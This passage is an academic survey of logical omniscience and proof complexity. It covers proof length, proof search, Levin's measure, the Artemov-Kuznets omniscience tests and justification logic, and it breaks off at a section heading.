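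According to Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, Gödel was the first person to study proof length, in a short 1936 paper that measures it in steps. Gödel compared a series of arithmetic systems. The first covers only numbers, the next adds sets of numbers, the next adds sets of those sets, and so on. Moving up a level makes new theorems provable and also shortens the proofs of some old ones. For any computable function h, however fast it grows, there are theorems provable at both levels that have a proof of some number k of steps at the higher level but no proof of h(k) steps or fewer at the lower.

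Gödel stated this *speed-up theorem* without publishing a proof. Buss's *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (1994) gives the first publicly known proof and shows that the speed-up is unbounded. Some infinite families of theorems all have proofs within a fixed number of steps at the higher level, but no fixed number is enough at the lower. So we cannot correct for the choice of system by multiplying every length by a constant, or by applying any other fixed formula.

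### Two open questions

If one proof system were always at least nearly as efficient as any other, proof length could be measured in that system. Nobody knows whether such a system exists, even for propositional logic.

The first open question is whether ordinary Frege systems have polynomial proofs of all tautologies. Cook and Reckhow conjectured that no conventional system does, and showed that some proof system has this property if and only if NP equals coNP. Haken's result shows that resolution lacks the property, but nobody has proved that Frege systems lack it. Krajíček describes some formulas that might be hard for them. An efficient function that turns strings of n bits into strings of 2n bits must miss most of the longer strings, and each formula states that such a function misses a particular one. A proof has to rule out all 2ⁿ inputs, and there may be no short way to do that.

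A positive answer would be awkward for the proposal to excuse reasoners from entailments that have only long proofs. Suppose every tautology had a Frege proof no longer than some fixed polynomial in the tautology's length. A reasoner whose limit on proof length grew at least as fast as that polynomial would then be expected to recognise every tautology. To excuse her, we would have to appeal to the difficulty of finding the proofs.

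The second question is whether there is an *optimal* proof system, one that simulates every other. If there is, no system offers a more generous standard for an infinite family of tautologies than having polynomial-size proofs in the optimal one. If there is not, then for every system there is another whose proofs the first cannot always match within any polynomial increase in length. Krajíček thinks there is most likely no optimal system, but adds that nobody can yet rule out that a Frege system is optimal.

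### Replies to the charge of arbitrariness

If proof length depends so heavily on the system, a critic can say that a limit on it reflects a logician's choice of rules and not anything about rationality. Bjerring and Skipper can reply that their R and n can vary with the agent. A proof-generating program has definite rules, so measuring its proofs by those rules is not arbitrary.

People's rules are harder to identify. Someone who quickly sees that a conditional is equivalent to its contrapositive may be using one rule or running through four steps without noticing. Testing her on other inferences might help to tell which, but such psychological evidence raises further questions. The measure also has a problem even if we know her rules. If her only rule were modus tollens, it would excuse her from inferring p from "p and q", however much she cared whether p was true. This is MacFarlane's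 complaint again, that the less logic we know, the freer we are. Her own rules may explain what she can infer, but to criticise her we need some rules that she ought to have.

Another reply is that the choice hardly matters because proof lengths in reasonable systems differ by at most a polynomial. For Frege systems the bound is tighter, and step counts differ by at most a constant factor. Suppose that adding contraposition never shortens a proof by more than a factor of four, and set the limit at 20 steps without it. Any entailment that takes at most 5 steps with contraposition is then within the limit, and any that takes more than 20 is beyond it. The choice of system affects only the entailments in between, not ones as easy as swapping the halves of a conjunction or as hard as those that need thousands of steps.

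The factor, however, depends on the system's rules. If a system has a difficult theorem as an axiom, the factor may have to be in the thousands. Polynomial agreement is weaker still, because it describes how proofs grow over an infinite family and allows almost any difference in a single case. Buss puts the size of the exponential Frege proof of the pigeonhole principle at about n⁴ × 3ⁿ. If we ignore constant factors, that is about 6 × 10⁸ for ten holes, whereas his polynomial estimate of n²⁰ gives 10²⁰. The polynomial estimate becomes the smaller one only at around sixty holes. Both are upper estimates, so shorter proofs may exist, but a bounded reasoner has to deal with particular cases rather than the limit as n grows.

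A better reply is to choose the system that best fits how people reason. This would justify including modus ponens as a single step and leaving out an axiom that merely states a difficult theorem. It would also count against using resolution as a measure for the pigeonhole principle, since people can use the concept of number, which resolution lacks. The measure would then be relative to human beings, but that is no objection if the aim is to say what they ought to recognise. Training still makes a difference, as Bjerring and Skipper's example of the logician and the first-year student shows, so one might start with rules that any competent adult can use and add others for people with special expertise.

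The pigeonhole principle and Boolos's inference suggest that this system should also let people define new concepts, because people often do this to make a long argument manageable. But a definition shortens the work only for someone who thinks of it. A student who knows that eleven is more than ten may not realise that 561 unlabelled clauses are about counting, and so may not find the short proof even though it exists.

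## The cost of finding a proof

A short proof is of no use to someone who cannot find it. Let N be the product of two 300-digit primes, and take the statement that N has a divisor between 2 and some smaller number M. If this is true, the axioms of arithmetic entail it, and the proof is little more than multiplying the two primes and observing that the result is N. Long multiplication takes about 90,000 single-digit multiplications, which a computer can do instantly. But finding the smaller prime by trying every candidate could mean testing about 10³⁰⁰ numbers.

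Better methods exist, but nobody knows an efficient one for non-quantum computers. Aaronson estimates that the fastest known method takes roughly 2^(∛n) steps for an n-digit number, though this estimate rests on unproved conjectures. He gives roughly 2^(√n) steps for the fastest method with a proven bound. Someone may still find an efficient method, although most internet cryptography depends on there being none. Recognising that such statements are true without finding the factor would be no easier. Anyone who could do that quickly for every M could find the smaller prime by halving the range in which it lies about a thousand times.

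If a limit on proof length is high enough to cover the multiplication of 300-digit numbers, a reasoner has to recognise all these statements. She would not have to if the limit were instead on the computing time that a given procedure needs to find a proof.

The same gap appears in propositional logic. Krajíček (2021), in *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search*, uses a function h that scrambles strings of n bits. It is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and it never gives the same result for two different strings. Let B(x) be a single bit of information about x that nobody can efficiently work out from h(x). For any result b, exactly one of these two formulas is a tautology:

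- If h(x) = b, then B(x) = 0.
- If h(x) = b, then B(x) = 1.

Someone who knows the string a that h turns into b can give a short proof of the correct formula. Since h never repeats a result, h(x) = b implies x = a, and so B(x) = B(a). Someone who does not know a could learn B(a) by searching for a proof of each formula and seeing which search succeeds. If that search were efficient, B(x) would be easy to work out, which contradicts the assumption that it is hard. The argument also assumes that the proof system has short proofs that h never repeats a result, and that functions of this kind exist. Cryptographers rely on their existence, but nobody has proved it.

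### Gödel's question

In his letter to von Neumann, Gödel (1956) asked how many steps the best possible machine would need, in the worst case, to decide whether a formula of first-order logic has a proof of n symbols. He stated that the number must grow at least in proportion to n, and he thought it might grow no faster than n or n². In that case, a mathematician could choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, it would be pointless to think further about the question. The letter came to light around 1989, and Urquhart (2010), in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, regards its question as arguably the first formulation of the P versus NP problem.

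Gödel was hopeful partly because he knew of other finite problems where a clever method replaces m steps of trial and error with about log m. He wondered whether primality testing was another, and it is now known to be in P. A computer can therefore establish that the 600-digit number N is not prime without finding either of its factors.

Buss (1995), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*, proved Gödel's lower bound and showed that deciding whether a formula has a proof of length at most n is NP-complete, even for propositional logic. The second result assumes that n is written in unary, as a row of n marks. In decimal, a limit of 10¹⁰⁰ takes only 101 digits to write, but a proof within that limit could be far too long to check in time polynomial in the length of the question.

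If P equals NP, some method finds proofs in time polynomial in their length, and the two measures never differ by more than a polynomial. Buss argues that Gödel was too optimistic. His premises are that discovering mathematical truths is inherently hard for people and machines, even working together, and that some of the hard parts amount to asking whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols, for an n that is not excessively large. He concludes that no machine can reliably answer such questions in anything like n or n² steps. The first premise is a judgement from experience, so the argument gives a reason to think Gödel was wrong but does not prove it.

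In propositional logic, a truth table puts an exponential limit on the work of deciding whether a formula is a tautology. First-order logic has no comparable limit. Suppose some computable function of a valid statement's length gave an upper bound on the length of its shortest proof. A machine could then test any statement for validity by checking whether any string up to that length is a proof of it, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no machine can test every statement for validity. So for every computable function, however fast it grows, there are valid statements whose shortest proofs are longer than the function's value.

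Finding a proof is harder when its length is measured in lines instead of symbols, because a line can have any length and there may be infinitely many candidate proofs with k lines. In *The undecidability of k-provability*, Buss (1991) showed that no algorithm can decide in general whether a formula has a proof of at most k lines in the sequent calculus, a standard proof system for first-order logic. This is true even for some fixed values of k. For such a k, no computable function of the formula limits the time needed to find such a proof when one exists, because otherwise an algorithm could search until that time ran out and then answer "no". A theory that counts steps in such a system can therefore classify an entailment as easy even though there is no general computable limit on the time needed to find its proof.

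### Searching for resolution proofs

The clearest result about proof search concerns resolution. A proof system is *automatizable* if some algorithm always finds a proof in time polynomial in the formula's size plus the length of its shortest proof. Atserias and Müller (2019) proved in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* that resolution is not automatizable unless P equals NP. So if P and NP differ, as most specialists believe, finding a refutation even roughly as short as the shortest is intractable.

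Deciding whether any assignment makes a formula F true is an NP-complete problem. A set of clauses can state that F has a resolution refutation of a certain length. If some assignment makes F true, this statement is false and has a short refutation. Every line of a refutation of F would have to be true under that assignment, and checking the lines one at a time leads to the last, the empty clause, which cannot be true. If no assignment makes F true, the lines cannot be checked this way. Refuting the statement would then mean showing that F has no resolution refutation of that length, and results of that kind are usually hard to prove.

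Atserias and Müller could not prove that the plain version of these clauses is hard to refute when F cannot be true, so they used a more complicated version. Let r be its size. If F can be true, this version has a refutation of length less than r^c, where c can be as close to 1 as one likes. If F cannot be true, every refutation is longer than 2^(r^(1/d)), where d can be as close to 2 as one likes. An algorithm that found nearly shortest refutations would finish quickly if F can be true and could not otherwise, so timing it would show whether F can be true.

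Atserias and Müller note that an algorithm can find tree-like resolution proofs in time only slightly more than polynomial in the length of the shortest one, so the theorem does not imply that every short proof is hard to find. Restricting resolution proofs to this form can make them much longer, but it can also make search easier relative to their length.

When proofs are limited to a few steps, the gap between a proof's length and the work of finding it also stays fairly small. The pigeonhole formula for four pigeons and three holes has 22 clauses, so the first resolution step has 231 possible pairs of clauses. Each step adds a clause, which gives 253 pairs for the second step and 276 for the third. An exhaustive search for a three-step proof therefore tries at most about 16 million sequences, which is easy for a computer. For a twenty-step proof, the maximum is about 2 × 10⁵³.

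The difficulty of finding a proof depends less on the number of steps than on the number of choices at each step. Someone who believes p₁ and a thousand conditionals leading from p₁ to p₁₀₀₁ needs a thousand uses of modus ponens, but she never has to choose what to infer, because only one new conclusion is available at a time. In Field's example of Russell's refutation of naive set theory, there are infinitely many conditions to choose from, so the difficulty of the search can explain why such a short proof went unnoticed.

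### A program for every entailment

The theorems about search concern infinite families of formulas, but a requirement of rationality applies to a particular entailment. For any one entailment, some program already contains the proof and simply prints it, which takes only as long as writing the proof down. For example, a program can prove that 1591 is not prime by printing 43 × 37. So if we measure how hard it is to find a proof by the running time of the fastest program that finds one, we are just measuring proof length again.

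Considering infinitely many formulas at once does not entirely remove the problem. Any program that searches for resolution proofs can be modified to check first whether the formula is a pigeonhole formula and, if it is, to write out the known short proof in a system that allows abbreviations. The new program is much faster on infinitely many formulas, but Krajíček doubts that it is really better, since it only remembers one type of simple formula.

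Krajíček points out that proofs of non-automatizability describe only how an algorithm's running time grows as formulas get larger, and give no lower bound for individual formulas. Atserias and Müller's result therefore cannot be used to decide whether a given person should have found the refutation of a given set of clauses. A theory of how hard proofs are to find needs some reason to exclude a program that has the answer built in, or to count the built-in answer as part of the difficulty.

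### Fixing the agent's algorithm

One way to exclude that program is to consider only the algorithm the agent uses. Halpern, Moses and Vardi took this approach in 1994 with a theory of *algorithmic knowledge*. As Halpern and Pucella present it, the agent has an algorithm that takes a formula and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". She knows the formula if the answer is "Yes". The algorithm is *sound* if "Yes" guarantees that the formula is true in every world she considers possible, and "No" guarantees that it is false in at least one of them.

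This gives a definite answer for a single entailment. Suppose Nora's algorithm takes her beliefs, applies modus ponens up to three times and then stops. It returns "Yes" for the March vote and "?" for a conclusion four steps away. A codebreaker's algorithm might multiply large numbers and test small divisors, but return "?" when asked for a factor of the 600-digit number N. Both algorithms need a limit on time or steps. Without one, an agent could run through truth tables for as long as necessary and know every tautology.

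The definition puts almost no restriction on what an agent can know. Halpern and Pucella review a theorem that for any finite list of formulas, some algorithmic model has an agent who knows exactly those formulas. The definition therefore allows agents as incompetent as a bare list of beliefs does. Requiring soundness rules out some lists but does not guarantee competence. An algorithm that always returned "?" would be sound, and so would one with "Yes" built in as its answer for Fermat's Last Theorem, even if the agent had no idea why the theorem is true. Sergei Artemov and Roman Kuznets have since proposed two tests that do compare a knowledge claim with its proof.

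Algorithmic knowledge works well for a computer program, whose algorithm we can read, but less well as a standard for people. We rarely know what algorithm a person is using, and even if we did, judging her by it would excuse bad reasoning. Bjerring and Skipper's R had the same difficulty.

### Charging for the length of the program

Leonid Levin's measure allows every program to compete but charges for its length as well as its running time. The cost of producing a string is the lowest value, over all programs that produce it, of

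length of the program in bits + log₂(number of steps it runs).

Each additional bit of program counts as much as doubling the running time. This weighting reflects the work of finding the program by trial and error. There are 2^ℓ programs of ℓ bits, and running each for t steps takes 2^ℓ × t steps in total. The base-2 logarithm of that number is ℓ + log₂ t.

Krajíček applies the measure to proofs. The cost of a tautology in a given proof system is the lowest cost at which a program that receives the tautology as input can produce any of its proofs. The table shows three invented programs for a tautology whose shortest proof has 10,000 bits.

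| Program | Length in bits | Steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints the proof, which is built in | 10,100 | 10,000 | 10,114 |
| Tries every string of 10,000 bits | 300 | 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 10,300 |
| Uses a method suited to the problem | 2,000 | 2³⁰, about a billion | 2,030 |

The program with the built-in answer is fast, but its cost includes every bit of the proof it contains. The exhaustive search has a short program but takes a long time to run, which adds to its cost. If no other program has a lower cost than the third, the cost of the tautology is 2,030.

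Krajíček proves that this number sets a minimum running time for every algorithm. An algorithm with a 2,000-bit program needs at least about 2³⁰ steps to prove this tautology, because otherwise the cost would be below 2,030. A method that tries all programs in order of cost finds a proof in at most 2^(Ci) steps, where i is the cost of the tautology and C is a constant. So the measure describes search time for a single formula, which complexity classes cannot do.

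Measuring the cost of finding a proof also gives sensible results in some cases where counting symbols does not. If ρ is a long, random formula, then "ρ or not ρ" is long too, and so is any proof of it. But a program given the formula only has to copy it, so the cost is small. The formulas based on the scrambling function h have short proofs but a high cost. For most choices of b, the cost grows faster than the logarithm of n, which is faster than it would grow if some fixed algorithm could find the proofs in polynomial time.

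One difficulty in using these numbers to judge a person is that the length of a program depends on the programming language, much as the length of a proof depends on the proof system. Translating from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, but just 40 extra bits multiply the search time by about a trillion. A fixed factor of that size matters little in a theory of growth rates, but it can greatly affect whether Nora can finish before the meeting.

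The measure also treats everyone as starting from nothing, but mathematicians have already learned many methods and do not have to find them by trial and error. Levin's definition can allow for this, because the program may receive additional input that does not count towards the measure. If that input includes what the reasoner has been taught, a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has a value near zero for someone who has memorised it and a very high value for a number theorist in 1980. The value then depends on how we describe the reasoner's education, which is at least a sensible thing for it to depend on.

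It is very hard to prove that a tautology's proofs are hard to find. Krajíček considers it a fundamental open problem to show, without unproved assumptions, that Levin's measure of this difficulty grows faster than the logarithm of the formula's length for some tautologies, in a proof system where nobody has yet found tautologies that require long proofs. Levin's measure therefore defines how hard it is to find a proof of a single formula, but gives us no practical way to determine that difficulty.

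### Knowing how to answer a class of questions

Aaronson proposes to judge a reasoner by whether she has a method for answering a whole class of questions in a reasonable time. This explains Stalnaker's example of 1591, since a person may have a fast method for multiplying numbers but not for factoring them. Similarly, a small child may have a method for confirming x + y = y + x for any particular numbers but be unable to understand the general statement that addition is commutative.

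Aaronson finds the same idea in how mathematicians talk about primes. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2^43,112,609 − 1. The description "the first prime larger than 2^43,112,609 − 1" also picks out a definite prime, and a program could eventually print its digits, but nobody would say that this description broke the record. Aaronson suggests that this is because there is a fast way to write out the digits of 2^k − 1 for any k, but nobody knows a method that provably finds the next prime with similar efficiency.

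This approach allows a reasoner's methods to be closed under combination without making her omniscient. In 1965 Alan Cobham gave axioms for the efficiently computable functions. Under these axioms, addition and multiplication are efficient, and if f and g are efficient, so is the function that applies f to the result of g. The axioms also allow repetition, within limits on the number of rounds and the size of the results. The smallest class that satisfies them contains exactly the functions computable in polynomial time. Easy inferences can form proofs of any length, but any fixed combination of polynomial-time methods still takes polynomial time, so combining such methods never yields a function that requires more than polynomial time.

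The first of Aaronson's three objections to his own proposal is that omniscience may return at the level of methods, since a person who can compute every function in the class would seem to have nothing left to learn. He replies that she may not have discovered a particular method, or may not realise what it computes. Explaining this would require a further theory of what she knows about methods, but he thinks the proposal already explains some ignorance, because there may be no fast method for answering some questions.

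His second objection is that every question belongs to many classes. It is easy to see that 432,150 is not prime if one treats it as a number ending in 0, but harder if one treats it only as a large number. Aaronson concludes that the reasoner must have a fast method for some class that includes the question, and must also recognise that the question belongs to that class. The student faced with 561 unlabelled pigeonhole clauses meets the first condition but not the second. Recognising which method applies takes additional effort, and Aaronson's proposal includes no way to measure it.

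The third objection, the one about chess, is that growth rates imply nothing about a single fixed case. Aaronson again answers that growth rates have usually been a good guide in practice. This is a reasonable answer when explaining why people generally cannot factor large numbers, but it is less satisfactory for deciding whether Nora should have recognised what her four statements entailed. Her inference would be just as easy if every general method for such problems took exponential time.

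### Costs relative to a task and a strategy

A more recent dissertation, *The problem of logical omniscience* (Estrup, 2025, University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign), develops a logical framework for computational tasks. The framework models how much effort an agent's inferences take as she carries out a given task using a strategy she has chosen. Estrup argues that explaining which consequences are accessible to an agent also requires work on semantics, pragmatics, computation, information theory and the philosophy of mind. The framework introduces "dynamic rule creation" and "incertitude", two ideas meant to give a more plausible account of how agents reason and what they know.

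Nora's case shows how the work of finding a proof depends on the task and the strategy. Suppose that besides her four statements she has a thousand unrelated pairs of beliefs, each of which yields one conclusion by modus ponens. If her task is to find out whether the vote moves to March, she can work backwards. She looks for a conditional that ends with the vote moving, then one that ends with there being no quorum, then one that ends with Ann missing the meeting. If there is only one of each, she needs three look-ups. If she instead works forwards from all her beliefs in no particular order, she may draw a thousand irrelevant conclusions before she completes the same three-step proof.

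The effort of finding a proof also depends on whether the reasoner can reuse what she has already proved. If she can use a proved rule as a single step from then on, she has to work through the four steps from a conditional to its contrapositive only once. The length of a proof in a fixed system cannot reflect this reduction in effort.

Measuring difficulty relative to an agent's strategy suits an account of what people can work out in practice. It also avoids the problem of the program with the built-in answer, as long as that program isn't the agent's strategy. But an agent can choose a strategy badly. Suppose Nora knows that she needs to find out about the March vote, but she works forwards through everything she believes and runs out of time. She could easily have found the answer with another strategy available to her. We can fault her for missing it only if we hold that she should have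 started from the question.

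## Tests that compare a knowledge claim with its proof

A theory of knowledge can account for the effort of reasoning without guessing at anyone's strategy if it requires every claim that someone knows something to contain enough information to lead to a proof of what is known. Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, develop this idea into two tests for formal theories that contain statements of the form "F is known". Their agent is like a correctly written chess program, which has all the relevant information and can draw conclusions from it, but lacks resources such as time. They think it fruitless to make such an agent less than omniscient by withholding some conclusions, because every long inference consists of steps that a rational agent can take. They let the agent know remote consequences, but they want the claim that she knows one to be longer when the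 consequence is harder to prove.

A theory *validates* a claim if the claim is one of its theorems. Let A be a claim that F is known, and let |A| be the size of A.

- A theory passes the *weak test* if there is a fixed polynomial P such that, whenever it validates A, F has a proof of size at most P(|A|).
- It passes the *strong test* if some algorithm can take any A that it validates and construct a proof of F in time polynomial in |A|.

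In papers from 2006 and 2009, Artemov and Kuznets called these the Logical Omniscience Test (LOT) and the Strong Logical Omniscience Test (SLOT). LOT concerns the length of a proof, and SLOT concerns the time needed to find one. A theory that passes SLOT also passes LOT, because an algorithm cannot write a proof longer than its running time allows. Both tests use Cook and Reckhow's broad definition of a proof system. The result of LOT depends on how one measures proof size, since every theory would pass if every proof counted as size 1.

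Artemov and Kuznets compare the proof with the claim that F is known, rather than with F itself, because even a short statement can give no help in proving it. Stating Fermat's Last Theorem brought nobody closer to knowing that it was true. The Four Colour Theorem, that four colours are enough to give neighbouring regions of any map different colours, has a formal proof in the proof-checking program Coq. A knowledge claim that included this proof would be very long, but a computer could use it to verify the theorem, although most people probably could not. If the tests used the size of F instead, adding the proof to the claim would not affect their results.

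### Why standard epistemic logic fails

In standard epistemic logic, the claim that F is known is KF, which is one symbol longer than F. KF is valid exactly when F is a theorem, and the logic's purely propositional theorems are exactly the tautologies of propositional logic. Suppose the logic has a proof system that passes the weak test with polynomial P.

1. Let F be a tautology with m symbols. The logic validates KF, which has m + 1 symbols.
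2. By the weak test, F has a proof of size at most P(m + 1).
3. A propositional formula that is not a tautology has no proof in the system.
4. A proof within this limit is therefore a certificate that F is a tautology, and one can check it in polynomial time. So the tautology problem is in NP.
5. The tautology problem is complete for coNP, so every problem in coNP is in NP. Exchanging "yes" and "no" gives the converse, so NP equals coNP.

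For the strong test, we could run the algorithm on KF for any propositional formula F, stop it at its time limit, and check whether it has written a correct proof of F. It will have done so exactly when F is a tautology. This would recognise tautologies in polynomial time, so P would equal NP.

The result assumes that these classes differ. Artemov and Kuznets object only to omniscience that no feasible amount of work could produce, so a logic whose theorems all had short proofs could pass the weak test even if its agent knew every theorem.

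Even if proofs are measured in lines instead of symbols, passing the weak test would imply that NP equals coNP. Artemov and Kuznets consider systems with finitely many axiom patterns and two rules, modus ponens and the rule that leads from F to KF. This implication holds because a certificate can give a proof's structure, meaning which pattern or rule produces each line and which earlier lines it uses. The certificate leaves out the lines themselves because a line might be enormous. A computer can work out the most general formula that a proof with this structure establishes, and check whether F is an instance of it.

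The rule that leads from F to KF makes the agent know every theorem at once, but replacing it does not solve the problem. If she knows only the axioms outright and can use modus ponens, the same claims KF are still theorems, and their proofs are no shorter. Duc's ⟨F⟩KA fails for a similar reason, since ⟨F⟩ does not measure effort.

### Adding information to the claim

Artemov and Kuznets then add information to the claim in stages. First they replace "F is known" with "F is known after n steps". An axiom takes one step. If A takes m steps and "if A then B" takes n, then B takes m + n + 1. They add n, rather than its number of digits, to the size of the claim, so a claim of a million steps counts as at least a million symbols long. Whenever the theory validates a claim with n steps, a special set of rules derives the claim in at most n lines. Converting this derivation into an ordinary proof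 of F at most triples the number of lines and adds a couple more, so the theory passes the weak test when proofs are measured in lines.

They conjecture that every theorem of the standard logic S4 has a counterpart with step numbers. (S4 adds to the basic logic of knowledge the principles that whatever an agent knows is true and that she knows that she knows it.) They report that Wang proved such a result for a similar system that counts steps differently.

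Someone can know the number of steps without knowing which steps to take. The next version of the claim also includes the order in which the steps combine, and the last version includes the axiom pattern that each starting line uses.

| What the claim contains | Result |
|---|---|
| F is known | fails both tests, unless NP = coNP |
| … and the number of steps | passes the weak test, counting lines |
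| … and how the steps fit together | passes the weak test, counting symbols |
| … and the axiom patterns they start from | passes the strong test |

The last version is essentially a form of justification logic, which logicians had already developed for other purposes.

### Justification logic

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justification Logic* (2011) introduces the subject with the question of how someone knows that Abraham Lincoln was tall. She would mention books and photographs rather than say that he is tall in every situation compatible with her knowledge. Justification logic therefore replaces KF with t:F, read "t is a justification for F". Here t is a *term*, an expression built from simpler justifications. Constants stand for justifications of axioms, and variables stand for justifications that the logic leaves unspecified.

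The main way to build terms is *application*, written with a dot. If s justifies "if A then B" and t justifies A, then s·t justifies B:

s:(A → B) → (t:A → (s·t):B).

Suppose x is Nora's reason to believe that the night train is not running, and u, v and w are her reasons to believe, in order, the three conditionals that lead from this to the vote moving to March. Then u·x justifies the claim that Ann will miss the meeting, v·(u·x) the claim that there is no quorum, and w·(v·(u·x)) the claim that the vote moves to March. The last term has three dots, one for each use of modus ponens.

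A term can record a complete proof in the same way. Let the constants a and b justify all instances of two axiom patterns used earlier, A → (B → A) and (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C)) respectively. With modus ponens, these are enough to prove "if p then p":

| Line | Formula | Source | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p → ((p → p) → p) | first pattern | a |
| 2 | (p → ((p → p) → p)) → ((p → (p → p)) → (p → p)) | second pattern | b |
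| 3 | (p → (p → p)) → (p → p) | modus ponens, lines 2 and 1 | b·a |
| 4 | p → (p → p) | first pattern | a |
| 5 | p → p | modus ponens, lines 3 and 4 | (b·a)·a |

The final claim is ((b·a)·a):(p → p). Leaving out brackets, its term has five symbols, one for each line of the proof.

If every axiom has a constant, every theorem has a term. An axiom's term is its constant, and whenever modus ponens adds a line to a proof, application produces a term for that line. The agent can therefore come to know any theorem, so she remains competent. Competence has to be a separate requirement because a theory can pass both tests by validating no claims. Justification logic without constants is such a theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes its agent as absolutely sceptical.

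Terms also distinguish between equivalent statements. Fermat's Last Theorem and "0 = 0" are equivalent in that both can be proved, but a proof of "0 = 0" is not a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. If v proves X and u proves that X and Y are equivalent, u and v can be combined into a proof of Y. So an agent who knows X can come to know Y, but her reason for Y must include a proof of the equivalence.

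### From the term back to the proof

To see why such claims pass the strong test, suppose an algorithm receives only the claim ((b·a)·a):(p → p). It begins with b·a. The constant b stands for the second pattern, and a stands for the first, written here as X → (Y → X) to avoid reusing letters. For modus ponens to apply, A → (B → C) must match X → (Y → X), so A and C are both X, and B is Y. The result is (X → Y) → (X → X).

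Next, the algorithm applies this result to a second instance of the first pattern, Z → (W → Z). X → Y must match Z → (W → Z), so X is Z and Y is W → Z. The result is Z → Z. Comparing this with p → p shows that Z is p. W can be any formula, and choosing p gives the proof in the table. The algorithm doesn't need to search for a proof, because the term determines every step.

In *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem*, Artemov and Kuznets give conditions that guarantee this result for six justification logics. Every axiom must have a constant, each constant may stand for at most one axiom pattern, and a computer must be able to find that pattern efficiently. The term must also not contain the operation +, which combines two justifications into one that supports whatever either of them supports.

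If a constant could stand for several patterns, or if the term contained +, the algorithm might have to try many combinations. An application with k candidates for one part and l for the other can have kl results, and these numbers multiply as the term grows. For such cases, Artemov and Kuznets prove only that the logic passes the weak test. If the claim instead lists the particular axioms that its constants stand for, it is longer, but the logic passes the strong test even with +, because particular formulas do not multiply in this way.

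The general theorem behind these results uses an unusual proof system, in which a valid claim t:F itself counts as a proof of F. Cook and Reckhow's definition permits this if an algorithm can check such claims in polynomial time. Finding a proof from the claim is then trivial. The example of p → p suggests that the term can also lead to an ordinary proof, but the lines of that proof may be very long. For instance, some short term justifies A → (A ∧ A). Each time a proof applies this implication, the current formula more than doubles in length, while the term grows by only a few symbols. After a hundred applications the formula has more than 2¹⁰⁰ symbols, but later steps can discard it, so F may still be short. Artemov and Kuznets treat the proof rebuilt from the term as polynomial in length, even when measured in symbols. If the proof follows the term step by step, this is true only if it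 can abbreviate long formulas.

The strong test covers only claims that come with a justification, so a theory that passes it may still be difficult to use for other questions. Artemov introduced the first justification logic, the Logic of Proofs, in 1995 as a counterpart of S4. *Derivability in the Logic of Proofs is Πp2-complete* (Milnikel, 2005) showed that deciding whether an arbitrary formula is a theorem of this logic is at least as hard as any problem in NP or coNP.

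### Theories, people and games

Neither test can determine whether Nora should have recognised that the vote moves to March. One reason is that they cover only theorems, and a theory of knowledge has no theorems about night trains. Artemov and Kuznets leave knowledge based on assumptions for future work, because it would require extending Cook and Reckhow's theory of proofs. If we instead consider the claim that Nora knows the tautology "if the four statements are true, the vote moves to March", the tests would still assess the theory that validates the claim, not Nora.

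A theory can also pass the tests and still let the agent know too much. Application gives her a justification for every conclusion that modus ponens yields from things she has justified, so the collapse argument still works. In the chain from p₁ through a thousand conditionals to p₁₀₀₁, she has a justification for p₁₀₀₁ whose term contains a thousand dots. *A logic of explicit knowledge* describes this growth as "a kind of resource measurement". The term shows how many steps were used, but the theory doesn't limit them, so it can pass the strong test while validating claims whose terms nobody could ever write down. To say what a reasoner ought to recognise, we would have to limit the length of the term, which again means choosing a limit and a set of rules.

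Artemov and Kuznets illustrate their approach by comparing tic-tac-toe with chess. A logically omniscient player would never lose at tic-tac-toe, so an adult who loses is not logically omniscient. One could say that she was unaware of a move or imagined an impossible position, but one could say the same of a losing chess player, so this does not explain why the games differ in difficulty. Artemov and Kuznets attribute this difference to proof size. On their view, feasible knowledge of a strategy that never loses should include enough information to recover a proof that it never loses.

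An average adult can remember a strategy for tic-tac-toe and the proof that it never loses, especially by using the symmetries of the board, which reduce the nine possible first moves to three: a corner, an edge or the centre. A child may be unable to remember so much structured information. She can learn the strategy by heart, but she would then be relying on her teacher's word that it works. Artemov and Kuznets observe that nobody had a chess strategy with a proof that it never loses, and they argue that such a proof was too complex for the technology of the time.

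This is a plausible account of the two games, but it does not follow from the tests. Aaronson's point about chess applies here too. Each game is a single case of fixed size, and a theory can pass even if a finite number of its claims have enormous proofs. The games differ in the actual size of their shortest proofs, which the weak test does not measure for individual claims.

The tests also assume that knowing F requires being able to prove it. Most people who know Fermat's Last Theorem know it because mathematicians have told them, and the claim that they know it this way is short. A theory that validated such claims for every theorem would fail the tests for the same reason as standard epistemic logic. The assumption is reasonable if the aim is to measure what an agent can work out for herself, which is how Artemov and Kuznets treat the child who learns a strategy on trust, but it is too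 strict for a theory of everything people know.

Later work in justification logic does represent knowledge that someone else has a proof. In a *zero-knowledge proof*, one party convinces another that she knows something, such as a password, without revealing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2022 analysis by Lehnherr, Ognjanović and Studer in which the protocol gives the second party a justification for believing that the first knows F. It does not give him a justification for believing, of any term t, that t is her reason. His evidence that she knows F would not help him construct her proof.

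## Counting assumptions instead of steps

Counting steps gives every application of a rule the same weight. *Semantics and proof-theory of depth bounded Boolean logics* (D'Agostino, Finger and Gabbay, 2013) counts only assumptions. If a reasoner already holds the information that "p and q" is true, inferring p adds nothing to the count, and neither do further steps of that kind. The count goes up when she has to suppose something she does not know, see what follows, and then check that the same thing follows from supposing the opposite.

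*A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability* (Baldi and Hosni, 2022) illustrates this difficulty with a puzzle by Hector Levesque. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, but over 80 per cent of people get this wrong, and most of them answer that it cannot be determined. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Jack is looking at her, and he is married. The proof is short, but it requires supposing first that Anne is married and then that she is not, because the puzzle leaves this open.

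### Reasoning from what one already holds

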